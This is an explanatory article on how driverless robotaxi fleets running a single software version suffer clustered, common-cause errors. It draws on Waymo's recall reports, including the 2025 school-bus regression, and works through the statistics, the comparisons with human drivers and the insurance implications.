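# Fleet-wide exposure when every driverless vehicle runs the same software version

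## How does one software version come to run on every vehicle in a fleet?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all of a vehicle's driving under set conditions, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. Most vehicles with such a system work as robotaxis, which passengers order by app. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest fleet in the United States, and the Chinese companies Pony.ai, WeRide and Baidu also run large fleets. Each company develops its own driving software and usually keeps a single approved version of it on the road. Its robotaxis then all have the same mistakes in their software, whereas human drivers learn separately and pick up their own bad habits.

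### What a release contains

A software release is a numbered or dated build of the driving software that the company has approved for use on its vehicles. Part of it consists of learned models, which are large mathematical functions whose parameters engineers fit to recorded or simulated driving instead of setting by hand. These models typically recognise objects in the sensor data and predict what other road users will do next, and in some systems they also choose the vehicle's path. Pony AI's management says in a stock-exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), that pre-training gives the model basic driving skills and reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) then improves its decisions in simulated traffic. The parameters usually stay fixed after training, so a robotaxi does not learn while driving, but engineers may use its recordings for the next release.

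The software combines learned models with hand-written rules, such as a rule to stay stopped while a school bus has its stop arm out, and numerical settings, such as the distance to keep from a parked car. It also depends on a detailed map of the streets it drives.

In May 2024 an empty Waymo car, pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley, hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo reported the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision. The pole had to stand within the boundaries of the road, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the drivable surface. The perception system had to give the pole a low "damage score". The pole had to lie in the car's intended path, and there had to be nothing else nearby that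 the car would have avoided anyway. Engineers call a situation that makes a defect produce an error the defect's trigger. All 672 of Waymo's driverless vehicles had this defect, and the report mentions one collision.

Waymo's software release dated 20 August 2025, which the company later had to account for, illustrates the process. Engineers had changed, among other things, how the ADS predicts what other road users intend to do. Developers normally test such a change in simulation and on the road before the company approves the build for cars without a driver. The company then sends the approved build wirelessly, as an over-the-air update, to a growing share of the fleet. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), broad deployment came in mid-September, about four weeks after the date on the release.

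On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The build with the new prediction method sometimes classified the car as an obstruction to the school bus, so the car moved off. Engineers identified the behaviour in October. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on a hotfix, a correction released outside the normal schedule. The build that removed the fault reached every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November.

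### Three ways to change a fleet

A fleet changes through three channels: driving software, maps, and operational restrictions, which limit where, when or in what conditions the vehicles may drive. Waymo's recall reports refer to all three. Every recall report has a field where the manufacturer explains how it has kept the defect out of vehicles still in production. For the school-bus fault, Waymo wrote that these vehicles "receive the latest software release". In the utility-pole recall, it added "and the latest map". For flooded roads, it wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that they "operate using the latest scope of operation".

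Driving software is usually the slowest of the three to update. Waymo took five days to install the new software after the utility-pole accident. It reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) that another release, which made collisions with gates and chains less likely, took seven weeks. Maps are released separately. In the utility-pole case, Waymo spent two weeks redrawing road edges near poles, and every affected vehicle was using the last map update two days after it came out.

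An operational restriction can take effect within hours. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. The same day, Waymo barred all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles from places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It used both weather-related controls and map changes to do this, so the channels are less separate in practice than in theory.

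The restriction kept the cars away from flooded roads but did not fix the defect. If one of those cars had reached a flooded road the next day, it would presumably have driven in just as the first one did. Such a restriction is often the best an operator can do while engineers work on new software. In November 2026 Waymo responded in the same way to a run of errors around closed freeway lanes, by taking its cars off freeways nationwide. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan connects this to a wider difficulty, which is that much of driving is social behaviour with no written rules.

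### Why operators keep to one version

Waymo can keep its whole fleet on one software version because it owns the cars. In its recall reports, Waymo repeatedly states that it owns every affected vehicle and knows which software each one has. Owners of private cars may put off an update for months or never install it, so a carmaker's customers end up with different versions. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* also notes that Waymo does not have to worry about owners who skip the update.

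Ownership makes a uniform fleet possible. Waymo does not explain in its recall reports why it wants one, but the reasons are fairly easy to infer. Test results apply to a particular build, so a company with four builds on the road would need four sets of results. The newest release also normally fixes every fault engineers have found so far, so a car on an older release is driving with known faults. New faults are also easier to notice in a uniform fleet. Waymo's engineers found the school-bus fault while investigating a rise in the rate of such events, and a rise like that stands out sooner when every mile the fleet drives is evidence about the same software.

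A fleet does not always run a single version. While a new release is spreading, some cars run it and others run its predecessor, as in Waymo's fleet during the seven-week changeover in late 2024. The software maker also does not always own the vehicles. An article on the Chinese news site DoNews, *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* (杨, 2026), describes an arrangement in which partners such as Uber buy Pony.ai's robotaxis and put them into service, while Pony.ai collects a licence fee for the technology over the life of each vehicle. The partners have committed to more than 4,000 vehicles on these terms. Pony.ai would presumably still supply the software, so the vehicles would remain exposed to a shared defect, but a second company may have a say in when a car is free to take an update.

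### How to read a US software recall

Much of the public evidence about defects in driverless fleets comes from recall reports, which are easy to misread. In the United States, a recall is a legal procedure in which the manufacturer notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and says what it is doing to address it. A recall of a fleet like Waymo's does not require taking any car to a garage, and because Waymo owns the vehicles, it does not have to send letters to owners either.

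Often the repair is already complete when the company files its recall report. Waymo had installed its improved software for gates and chains on the whole fleet by 26 December 2024 and filed the recall the following May, which it said was to meet its reporting obligations. In other cases, the report came before the new software. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a report dated 12 June 2026 about cars that drove into freeway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) states that Waymo began installing new software for that defect on 16 June, having restricted freeway driving in the meantime. Waymo filed the flood recall on 1 May, when only restrictions were in place, according to the date in NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

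Waymo's two latest recalls also differ in whether the company had a fix before it filed. Waymo announced both on 20 November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One covered cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, a problem Waymo had solved before filing. The other covered cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and Waymo still had no remedy for it at the end of the month, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. A Waymo spokesperson said the company filed both on 19 November, in a statement that Wilkins (2026) reprinted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

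| Defect | Vehicles | ADS generation | Changes to the fleet | Date of report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility poles (NHTSA) | 672 | 5th | Software and map, 29 May to 6 June 2024 | 10 June 2024 |
| Gates and chains (NHTSA) | 1,212 | 5th | Software, 7 November to 26 December 2024 | 12 May 2025 |
| School buses (NHTSA) | 3,067 | 5th | Software, 5 to 17 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 |
| Flooded roads (NHTSA) | 3,791 | 5th and 6th | Restrictions, 20 April 2026; final remedy in development | 1 May 2026 |
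| Freeway construction zones (NHTSA) | 3,871 | 5th | Restrictions first; software, 16 to 29 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 |
| Police hand signals (Rivers) | 4,488 | 5th and 6th | Software, before the report | 19 November 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes (Rivers) | 4,488 | 5th and 6th | No freeway driving; no final remedy by 30 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 |

The report form also asks for the estimated percentage of vehicles with the defect. In a recall of a mechanical part, that percentage may be small because only some units from a batch are bad. Waymo answered 100% in the table's five reports from 2024 to July 2026, meaning that every vehicle carried the faulty software, though very few made the error. Waymo and NHTSA knew of 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers over about two years, among 1,212 vehicles. The school-bus fault led to 12 citations among 3,067 vehicles, but there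 must have been more than 12 errors, since the first known one brought no citation.

Some of these defects were latent, meaning that they were already in the software and showed only when a particular situation arose. Others were regressions, meaning that a new release introduced a fault into behaviour that had worked before. The production dates in a recall report can help distinguish the two. For utility poles, gates, floods and construction zones, Waymo gave a period that starts on 17 March 2022, which suggests latent defects. This is weak evidence about any single release in between, since Waymo may have counted every release before the fix. For school buses, the period starts with the release of 20 August 2025, and Waymo wrote that the behaviour appeared only then. This regression also involved older features, which stop a car from obstructing buses and had caused no such trouble until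 the predictions they used changed.

A defect present in every vehicle does not necessarily show in many of them at once. The utility-pole defect was in the whole fleet but caused only one reported collision, because its four conditions seldom coincide. The construction-zone defect appeared in clusters. On 19 April 2026 Waymo recorded five cases in Phoenix of cars driving past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks, and on 18 May seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Thousands of other Waymo cars ran the same software on those days without error. The cars that erred together had met similar roadworks on the same day, so a cluster needs a common trigger as well as common software.

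### How large the fleets are

Waymo's November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet in the United States. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported that the company plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. Collins (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*, added an intermediate goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026.

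Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 and aimed for 3,500 by the end of the year. WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles on 31 July, according to Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026). The latest figures for Baidu's service, Apollo Go, cover reach and distance. It had reached 30 cities by October and logged about 34 million kilometres of automated driving in the third quarter, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026).

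Each company numbers its own hardware and software generations, so the numbers are not comparable between companies. Pony.ai has three seventh-generation models in driverless service, which it developed with Toyota and the Chinese carmakers BAIC and GAC. Waymo runs its fifth-generation automated driving system on its older cars and its sixth on its new Ojai vans, which the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr builds.

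Outsiders can't easily tell whether a fault in one generation is also in the next. When Waymo recalled its fifth-generation system over construction zones, InsideEVs expected the new vans to be unaffected because they use the sixth. But Waymo had limited that recall to vehicles capable of driverless freeway operation, so the vans may have been excluded only because they were not yet driving on freeways. Five months later, Waymo's recall over closed freeway lanes covered both generations.

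## How do the errors of a driverless fleet differ from those of human drivers?

Two errors are independent if one does not change the probability of the other, so that $P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B)$. When a driver in Phoenix runs a red light, there is no reason to expect a stranger across town to run one too. When several units fail from one shared cause, such as a defect in software they all run, the failures are not independent, and engineers call this a common-cause failure.

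The number of errors a fleet makes doesn't determine whether those errors are independent. A fleet of identical vehicles can make as many errors in a year as the same number of human drivers, or far fewer, and still make them in a very different pattern.

### Two fleets with the same average

If 4,000 human drivers each have a 1 in 4,000 chance of making a particular error on a given day, and their errors are independent, they make one error a day on average. On 37% of days nobody makes the error, and on another 37% exactly one driver does. The probability of ten or more errors on the same day is about 1 in 9 million, so such a day would occur about once every 25,000 years.

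A fleet of 4,000 vehicles with identical software might have a defect that has no effect on most days. Its trigger, perhaps a road closed in an unusual way, occurs on 1 day in 100, and on such a day each vehicle has a 1 in 40 chance of making the error. The chance isn't higher because many vehicles never pass the place, and those that do arrive at different speeds and in different traffic. The fleet makes about 100 errors on a trigger day, usually between 80 and 120, which again averages one error a day over 100 days.

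| | 4,000 independent drivers | 4,000 identical vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors a day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without an error | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more errors in a day | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 100 |
| Typical worst day in ten years | 6 errors | about 120 errors |
| Variance of the daily count | 1 | 100 |

The identical fleet would look perfect for long stretches, with an even chance of going 69 days without an error, whereas the human drivers would almost never go a week without one. A single error also signals much more risk for the rest of the identical fleet. If one human driver errs, the chance that each of the others errs that day is still 1 in 4,000. If one of the identical vehicles errs, that means it is a trigger day, and the chance for every other vehicle rises to 1 in 40.

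### Where the factor of 100 comes from

The variance in the last row is the average squared distance of the daily count from its mean. For independent drivers it is $Np(1-p)$, where $N$ is the number of drivers and $p$ is each driver's chance of an error. With 4,000 drivers who each have a 1 in 4,000 chance, the variance is almost exactly 1.

For the identical vehicles, let $q$ be the chance that a day brings the trigger and $r$ each vehicle's chance of an error on such a day. The variance of the daily count $S$ then has two parts:

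$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = q\,Nr(1-r) + q(1-q)(Nr)^2$$

The first part of the variance, 0.975, comes from chance differences among trigger days, some of which bring 90 errors and some 110. The second part, 99, comes from the difference between trigger days and all other days. The total is 99.975, about 100 times the variance for the human drivers.

A more general formula covers any group whose members all have the same error rate, whatever makes their errors go together:

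$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = Np(1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho]$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two vehicles. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two vehicles always err together. In the example $\rho$ is about 0.025, which is easy to miss when comparing two vehicles. But a fleet of 4,000 contains about 8 million pairs, and the correlation counts once for every pair.

Adding vehicles evens out independent errors but not the risk that identical vehicles share. With 20,000 vehicles, the number Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027, both averages rise to five errors a day. For the independent drivers, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance, and a fair measure of a typical swing) falls from 100% of the average at 4,000 vehicles to 45% at 20,000. For the identical vehicles, it is about ten times the average at either size.

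The trigger has to be rare to produce such bad days, though. If it were present every day, $q$ would be 1, the second part of the variance would vanish, and the daily count would vary no more than for independent drivers. The school-bus regression was probably closer to this case, since a large fleet meets stopped school buses every school day. Errors of that sort cluster in the weeks between the faulty release and its correction.

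The example also exaggerates by assuming that one trigger can reach the whole fleet, when a closed ramp in Phoenix can affect only cars in Phoenix. When triggers are rare, clustering multiplies the variance, compared with independent errors, by roughly the typical cluster size plus one. The largest single-day cluster in Waymo's reports on freeway closures is seven cars. If that size were typical, the factor would be about 8.

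### Clusters on the road

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup through Phoenix. The pickup faced backwards at an angle, sticking out across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. An empty Waymo car hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second empty Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) says the software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go because its orientation did not match the tow truck's. The software presumably predicted that a vehicle would move roughly the way it points. Waymo began installing a correction nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January 2024.

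If the two Waymo cars' collisions with the truck had been independent errors, the second would have been very unlikely. Even if a Waymo car hit something every 10,000 miles, the next one to drive a mile near that truck would have had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision. Because both cars ran the same software, the first collision was a good reason to expect the second.

Reliability researchers have known for decades that software failures tend to cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain this using a failure region, the set of all inputs on which a program fails. The program receives a sequence of inputs from the outside world, and once that sequence enters the failure region it may stay there, causing one failure after another. One of their examples is a driverless car that makes several mistakes in a row after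 a sudden change in driving conditions. They describe successive runs of one program, but in a fleet several copies of the program can be in the same failure region at once. The tow truck is an almost literal example, since it carried the trigger down the road to the next car.

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix mistakenly drove into a freeway construction zone. Five cars made the same error there on 19 April, as did seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the 19 April cluster until it had improved how its cars detect and respond to closures, and restricted it again after the May cluster. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported no collisions or injuries from these 13 events.

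The two clusters probably had slightly different triggers. In Phoenix, the cars failed to act on signs at a ramp. In the Bay Area, according to the recall report NHTSA published, they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The June software addressed both recognition and priorities, and made cars slow down whenever they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help cars that had entered one. Its cars began to return to freeways on 25 June.

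The errors recurred in the autumn, when Waymo recorded eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins notes that they involved both its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. On 6 November Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that road crews had closed with cones. The Machine Record's unsigned summary, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, reports that California's regulator placed three such entries near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on separate occasions. If these were the same three, the cars made the error one after another in one small area, much as in 2023. On 10 November, according to Rivers, another car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic and drove briefly onto the shoulder. None of the 11 closed-lane events led to a collision or an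 injury.

The gap between June and October may exist because the June software worked for closures like those in the spring but did not cover some difference in the autumn closures. It may also exist only because the count in the November recall starts on 1 October. Either way, the June remedy did not remove the common cause.

A rough calculation shows how poorly the spring events fit the assumption that errors occur independently. Waymo's recall report dates 13 events to three days in the 38-day period from 11 April to 18 May. If each event had fallen on a random day in that period, the chance of all 13 landing on three days or fewer would be less than 1 in 20 billion. Freeway restrictions applied for part of that time, but even with only ten days of normal driving, the chance would be about 1 in 50,000. The true figure is less extreme than either, because Waymo also mentions "other events"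 without dating them and may have listed these 13 because they were clustered.

### Would human drivers have made the same errors?

A cluster of errors does not by itself show that shared software caused them. A badly marked closure can also mislead human drivers, so that their errors cluster in one place on one day. Human errors have other shared causes, such as black ice, a holiday with heavy drinking, or a junction with poor visibility. No real group of 4,000 drivers makes errors as independently as the one in the example.

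Most of these causes, however, concentrate errors only moderately. Suppose that bad weather on 1 day in 10 makes every driver ten times as likely to err as on a good day, and that the average is still one error a day. The variance in daily errors is then about 3, compared with 1 for independent errors and about 100 for the identical fleet. To match that fleet, human drivers would have to make practically all of their errors on 1 day in 100. Human drivers do sometimes face a shared cause that strong, such as a sudden fog bank on a motorway, but such conditions make up a small part of ordinary driving.

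The direct test would compare driverless cars and human drivers at the same closure. Suppose 50 Waymo cars came to the Bay Area cones on 18 May and seven of them, or 14%, drove in. If 14% of human drivers also drove in, the closure was mostly at fault, but if only 1 in 1,000 did, the software was. Waymo's recall report doesn't give the number of its cars that passed without error or any figure for human drivers, and no such comparison appears to be public. Waymo may be able to make one, since its cars' sensors record the traffic around them.

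The limited evidence is mixed on whether the software or the sites better explain these errors. A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told The Washington Times (2026) that "the lanes were kind of all merging", which suggests a layout that might have confused a person as well. The excessive priority on avoiding other hazards, however, came from Waymo's software, and human drivers have no reason to share it. In the 2023 case, many human drivers presumably passed the crooked pickup in the minutes between the two collisions, and Waymo doesn't mention any of them hitting it. The software probably explains more than the sites do, but nobody can say how much more.

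Human drivers would be less likely than the fleet to all make the same mistake, even at a closure that confused everyone. Some would know about the roadworks from driving there regularly. Others would be following a car that had stayed out of the closed lane, or would be slow and cautious by habit. These differences keep the correlation between any two drivers' errors low, whereas seven Waymo cars running the same software differ only in what they encounter on the way.

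### If the average is much lower, do clusters matter?

These differences may seem unimportant if driverless cars crash far less often than people do. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, by the security technologist Schneier, quotes a neurosurgeon who made this case in *The New York Times*, calling driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" and comparing them to a drug so effective that doctors end the trial early because it would be wrong to keep giving anyone the placebo. More than 39,000 people died on American roads in the year before the article.

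Schneier contrasts this with the view of an author whose forthcoming book is *Driving Intelligence*, who objects that regulators would halt a drug trial after so many deaths and injuries. That objection is weak because doctors stop a trial for harm when patients do worse with the drug than without it, and some deaths occur in many trials of good drugs.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. By its estimate, they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or about 3 instead of about 58.

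Waymo made this comparison itself, and it involves some judgement. The company adjusts the figures for human drivers upward because about a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police. It also weights those figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

An independent study reached a similar result for injuries. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used the reports that operators must send to NHTSA. These include trivial bumps that a human driver would never report, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They decided that 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles between 2021 and 2024 were serious enough, or possibly serious enough, for a police call. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of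 human drivers in the same areas.

Teoh works for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) gives more of the results. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent than with human drivers, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

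Correlation does not change the expected number of errors, which is $Np$ whether the vehicles err separately or all together. Both fleets in the example therefore average one error a day. A pedestrian who crosses in front of these cars every morning runs the same risk in either case. If only total harm matters and the average is accurate, the reply succeeds and clustering matters little.

### How certain is the average?

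When failures cluster, a good record is less informative about the average failure rate. Salako and Zhao use a simple model in which software has an overall probability of failing on any one run and a separate probability of failing on a run that immediately follows a failure. If runs are independent, the two probabilities are equal.

Software that fails on 1% of runs has practically no chance of completing 10,000 runs without a failure if its failures are independent. If each failure instead has a 99.9% chance of being followed by another, failures come in spells of about 1,000. With the same overall failure rate, the software then has about a 90% chance of completing the 10,000 runs without a failure, because spells begin so rarely. A clean record can therefore come from good software or from bad software that has not yet run under the conditions that make it fail.

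Salako and Zhao conclude from this that if an assessor starts with too little confidence in the software, a long run of successes will eventually lower that confidence further. In some scenarios, a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a perfect one, presumably because scattered failures are evidence that failures do not cluster. They also find cases where assuming independence does no harm.

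Waymo's comparison with human drivers would probably hold even if its crashes were clustered. The company calculates its error margins with a Poisson method, which assumes that crashes are independent, so clustering would make the true margins wider. If its injury crashes were clustered as tightly as the Bay Area freeway errors, the variance would be eight times larger and the upper end of the range would be about 260 crashes, still far below the human figure of 1,020.

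Most of these crashes also seem to be nearly independent of one another. About half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were themselves rear-ended only 40% less often. Many of the remaining crashes therefore probably begin with an error by the human driver behind, a different driver each time.

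A larger gap in the comparison is that both Waymo and IIHS excluded freeways from the human figures, so neither result shows how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers at a closed freeway lane. IIHS's data also end in 2024, and Waymo's cars did not drive on freeways without a human driver in the years covered. The 82% figure therefore applies to different roads from those where the closure events happened.

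An average also cannot include a trigger that has not happened yet. A situation that arises once in ten years has about a 60% chance of not turning up in any given five. Waymo's cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, so nearly one in five of the 4,488 vehicles in the fleet would have to injure someone on the same day to cancel out that record. For crashes that cause serious injury or death, the difference is only 55, so about one vehicle in 80 would be enough. This margin is smaller because such crashes are rare with human drivers too. Nothing close to either scenario has happened, and the known clusters have injured nobody.

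*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper, calculated that driverless cars would have to drive between hundreds of millions and hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate how reliably they avoid injuries and deaths. Waymo's 271 million miles are at the low end of that range, which is probably enough for a firm conclusion about injuries but not about deaths.

### Who bears the cost of a bad day?

Even a perfectly known average leaves something out if 100 errors on one day do more harm than 100 errors on separate days. Suppose that a day with $s$ errors costs $cs + ks^2$, where $c$ is the ordinary cost of an error and $k$ measures how much worse errors become when they coincide. The average cost per day is then

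$$c\,E[S] + k\,\big(\mathrm{Var}(S) + E[S]^2\big)$$

If $k$ is zero, only the average number of errors matters and the public-health argument is complete, but if $k$ is positive, the variance matters too. In the example, the bracketed term is 2 for the independent drivers and about 101 for the identical vehicles. The dispute over clustering is therefore largely about the size of $k$, which will differ from one kind of harm to another.

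Insurers have the clearest reason to care about this difference. They can promise to pay for crashes because the total over many independent drivers is predictable, and they must hold enough money for a bad year. The 4,000 independent drivers make 365 errors in an average year and about 410 in a once-in-a-century bad year. The identical vehicles also average 365, but their once-in-a-century year brings nearly 900, because the trigger occurs on about nine days instead of the usual three or four. An insurer charging the same average premium would therefore need a much larger reserve for the identical vehicles.

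Insurers use the term accumulation for many claims arising from a single event. Hailstorms and floods are the traditional examples, and shared software has become another. A November 2026 headline in Claims Journal put insured losses from a Microsoft outage at between $100 million and $700 million. A defect in a driverless fleet could in principle produce claims in the same way, but the closest example in Waymo's record is the two collisions with the towed pickup, which caused only minor damage.

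IIHS president David Harkey accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but says the current data system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Operators have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every crash description by hand will not be feasible as the fleets grow. Outsiders can see a sudden cluster of errors only if someone is counting errors and miles as they happen.

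Emergency services have limited capacity. A fire department or a towing company can send crews to six incidents on its worst day in ten years, but if there were 120 in one day, some people would have to wait. A real cluster is likely to be local, so the calls would all go to the same few stations. The clusters seen so far have been small enough that this is hardly a problem. Seven cars in a closed lane are a nuisance that one city can handle, and $k$ is probably close to zero for most of the harm they cause.

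An error by one driverless car can harm its operator because it counts as evidence about every vehicle in the fleet, whereas other taxi drivers in a city keep working after one human driver does something terrible. According to Teoh and colleagues, Uber and Cruise each had a single crash that was enough to damage public confidence and end the company's driverless programme. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian along the road.

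Work-zone crews are the people most exposed to the freeway errors. California's regulator cited the risk to them when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November, after what its spokesperson called "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. A human who drives into a work zone may just be one bad driver, but if the car is one of several thousand running the same software, the next one may well do it again.

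## What happened when faulty updates reached vehicles on the road?

The school-bus fault of autumn 2025 is the clearest public case of a faulty update spreading through a driverless fleet. It came with a specific release, so it can be traced from the change that caused it to the hotfix that removed it.

Carmakers have had similar trouble with over-the-air updates to ordinary cars. In October 2021, Tesla released an update that made cars brake for no reason. In November 2023, Rivian sent customers the wrong build. In October 2025, an update to a Jeep plug-in hybrid model could cut the power while the car was moving. All these cars had human drivers, so the incidents are limited evidence about driverless vehicles, but the companies' accounts of them are unusually precise.

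### A new prediction and an old rule

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped. The features that keep Waymo's cars from holding up buses are useful in other situations, such as when a robotaxi is blocking a city bus that is about to pull away from a stop.

Whether a car is in a bus's way depends on what the bus will do next, since a car doesn't obstruct a bus that will stay at the kerb for another minute. The features therefore rely on the part of the software that predicts other road users' behaviour, and the release of 20 August 2025 changed how that part makes its predictions.

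According to the recall report that NHTSA published, the software prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped when the new predictions indicated that a waiting car was in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo doesn't explain which predictions were wrong. The simplest guess is that the new method more often predicted that a stopped school bus would start moving.

The fault came from combining the older features with the new prediction method. The older features had not changed, so they would still have passed a test that used the old predictions. The new method may even have been more accurate on average than the old one, across all the cars, cyclists and pedestrians it had to predict. A test would have found the fault only by running the two together in a scenario with a stopped school bus.

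The hotfix changed the ranking so that a car waiting for a school bus no longer moves off just because the software calculates that it is in someone's way. Waymo seems to have kept the new prediction method, since it mentions neither restoring the old one nor rolling the vehicles back to an earlier release. It gives no reason, but a rollback to the early August software would also have brought back any faults fixed since then.

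### Eight weeks from the first event to the last update

Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet.

On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and drove away along the other side past the stop arm. Wessling (2025), in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*, reports that the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV aired a video of a Waymo passing a school bus that month. The Atlanta event may be the one Waymo's monitoring found, although Waymo describes only a car that slowed to 5 mph and then continued.

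NHTSA had only that one media report on 17 October, when it opened a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect investigation. In its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had very likely done something similar already. The earliest of the 12 citations for the fault dates from 25 September.

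At that mileage, the fleet drove about 18 million miles between mid-September and 17 November, when the last car received the hotfix. Twelve citations over that distance is one for every 1.5 million miles, which would take someone who drives 13,000 miles a year more than a century to cover. The rise in the fleet-wide rate revealed the fault. No single car's record could have done so, and the fault could easily have gone unnoticed in a small first group of cars.

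The last citation dates from 14 November, nine days after Waymo began installing the hotfix. The car involved was presumably still running the old software. Waymo does not mention restricting operations in the meantime, unlike after the flooded-road incident in April 2026.

### What Austin's cameras recorded

Much of the public evidence about this fault comes from Austin. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin Independent School District installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass them illegally. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, points out that reports from Atlanta depend on somebody seeing the car pass a bus illegally. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he suggests that other districts consider such cameras when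 robotaxis arrive. Similar violations may have gone unrecorded in cities without cameras.

Waymo wrote to the Austin district on 5 November that software updates were in place to solve the problem. On 20 November the district's lawyer replied that five more violations had happened since then. By then the district had documented 19. In one, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

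The five violations after the letter don't necessarily show that the hotfix failed. Installation only began on 5 November and took until the 17th, so some or all of the five cars may still have been running the faulty release. If Waymo's letter meant that the whole fleet had the hotfix, it was premature.

The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. NHTSA's head of defect investigations then emailed the company to ask whether it would stop during those hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Eight days later, on 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses.

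Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo kept its cars on the road because, it said, the updated software already handled school buses better than human drivers did. If that were true, pausing service at school times, as the district asked, could have made the streets slightly less safe, because some passengers would have ridden with human drivers instead. The argument depends on that comparison, and Waymo had not published figures that would let the district check it. The district's request covered about eight hours a day in one city, a small restriction compared with Waymo's later withdrawals from freeways.

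Koopman lists milder measures that Waymo could have taken: putting safety drivers in the cars, or using bus-tracking apps to steer the cars away from school buses.

### Why the violations continued

In early December the district lent Waymo seven school buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two of its cars. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed the test. The total reached 24 by mid-January 2026. Every affected car had received the hotfix by then, so old software can't explain these later cases.

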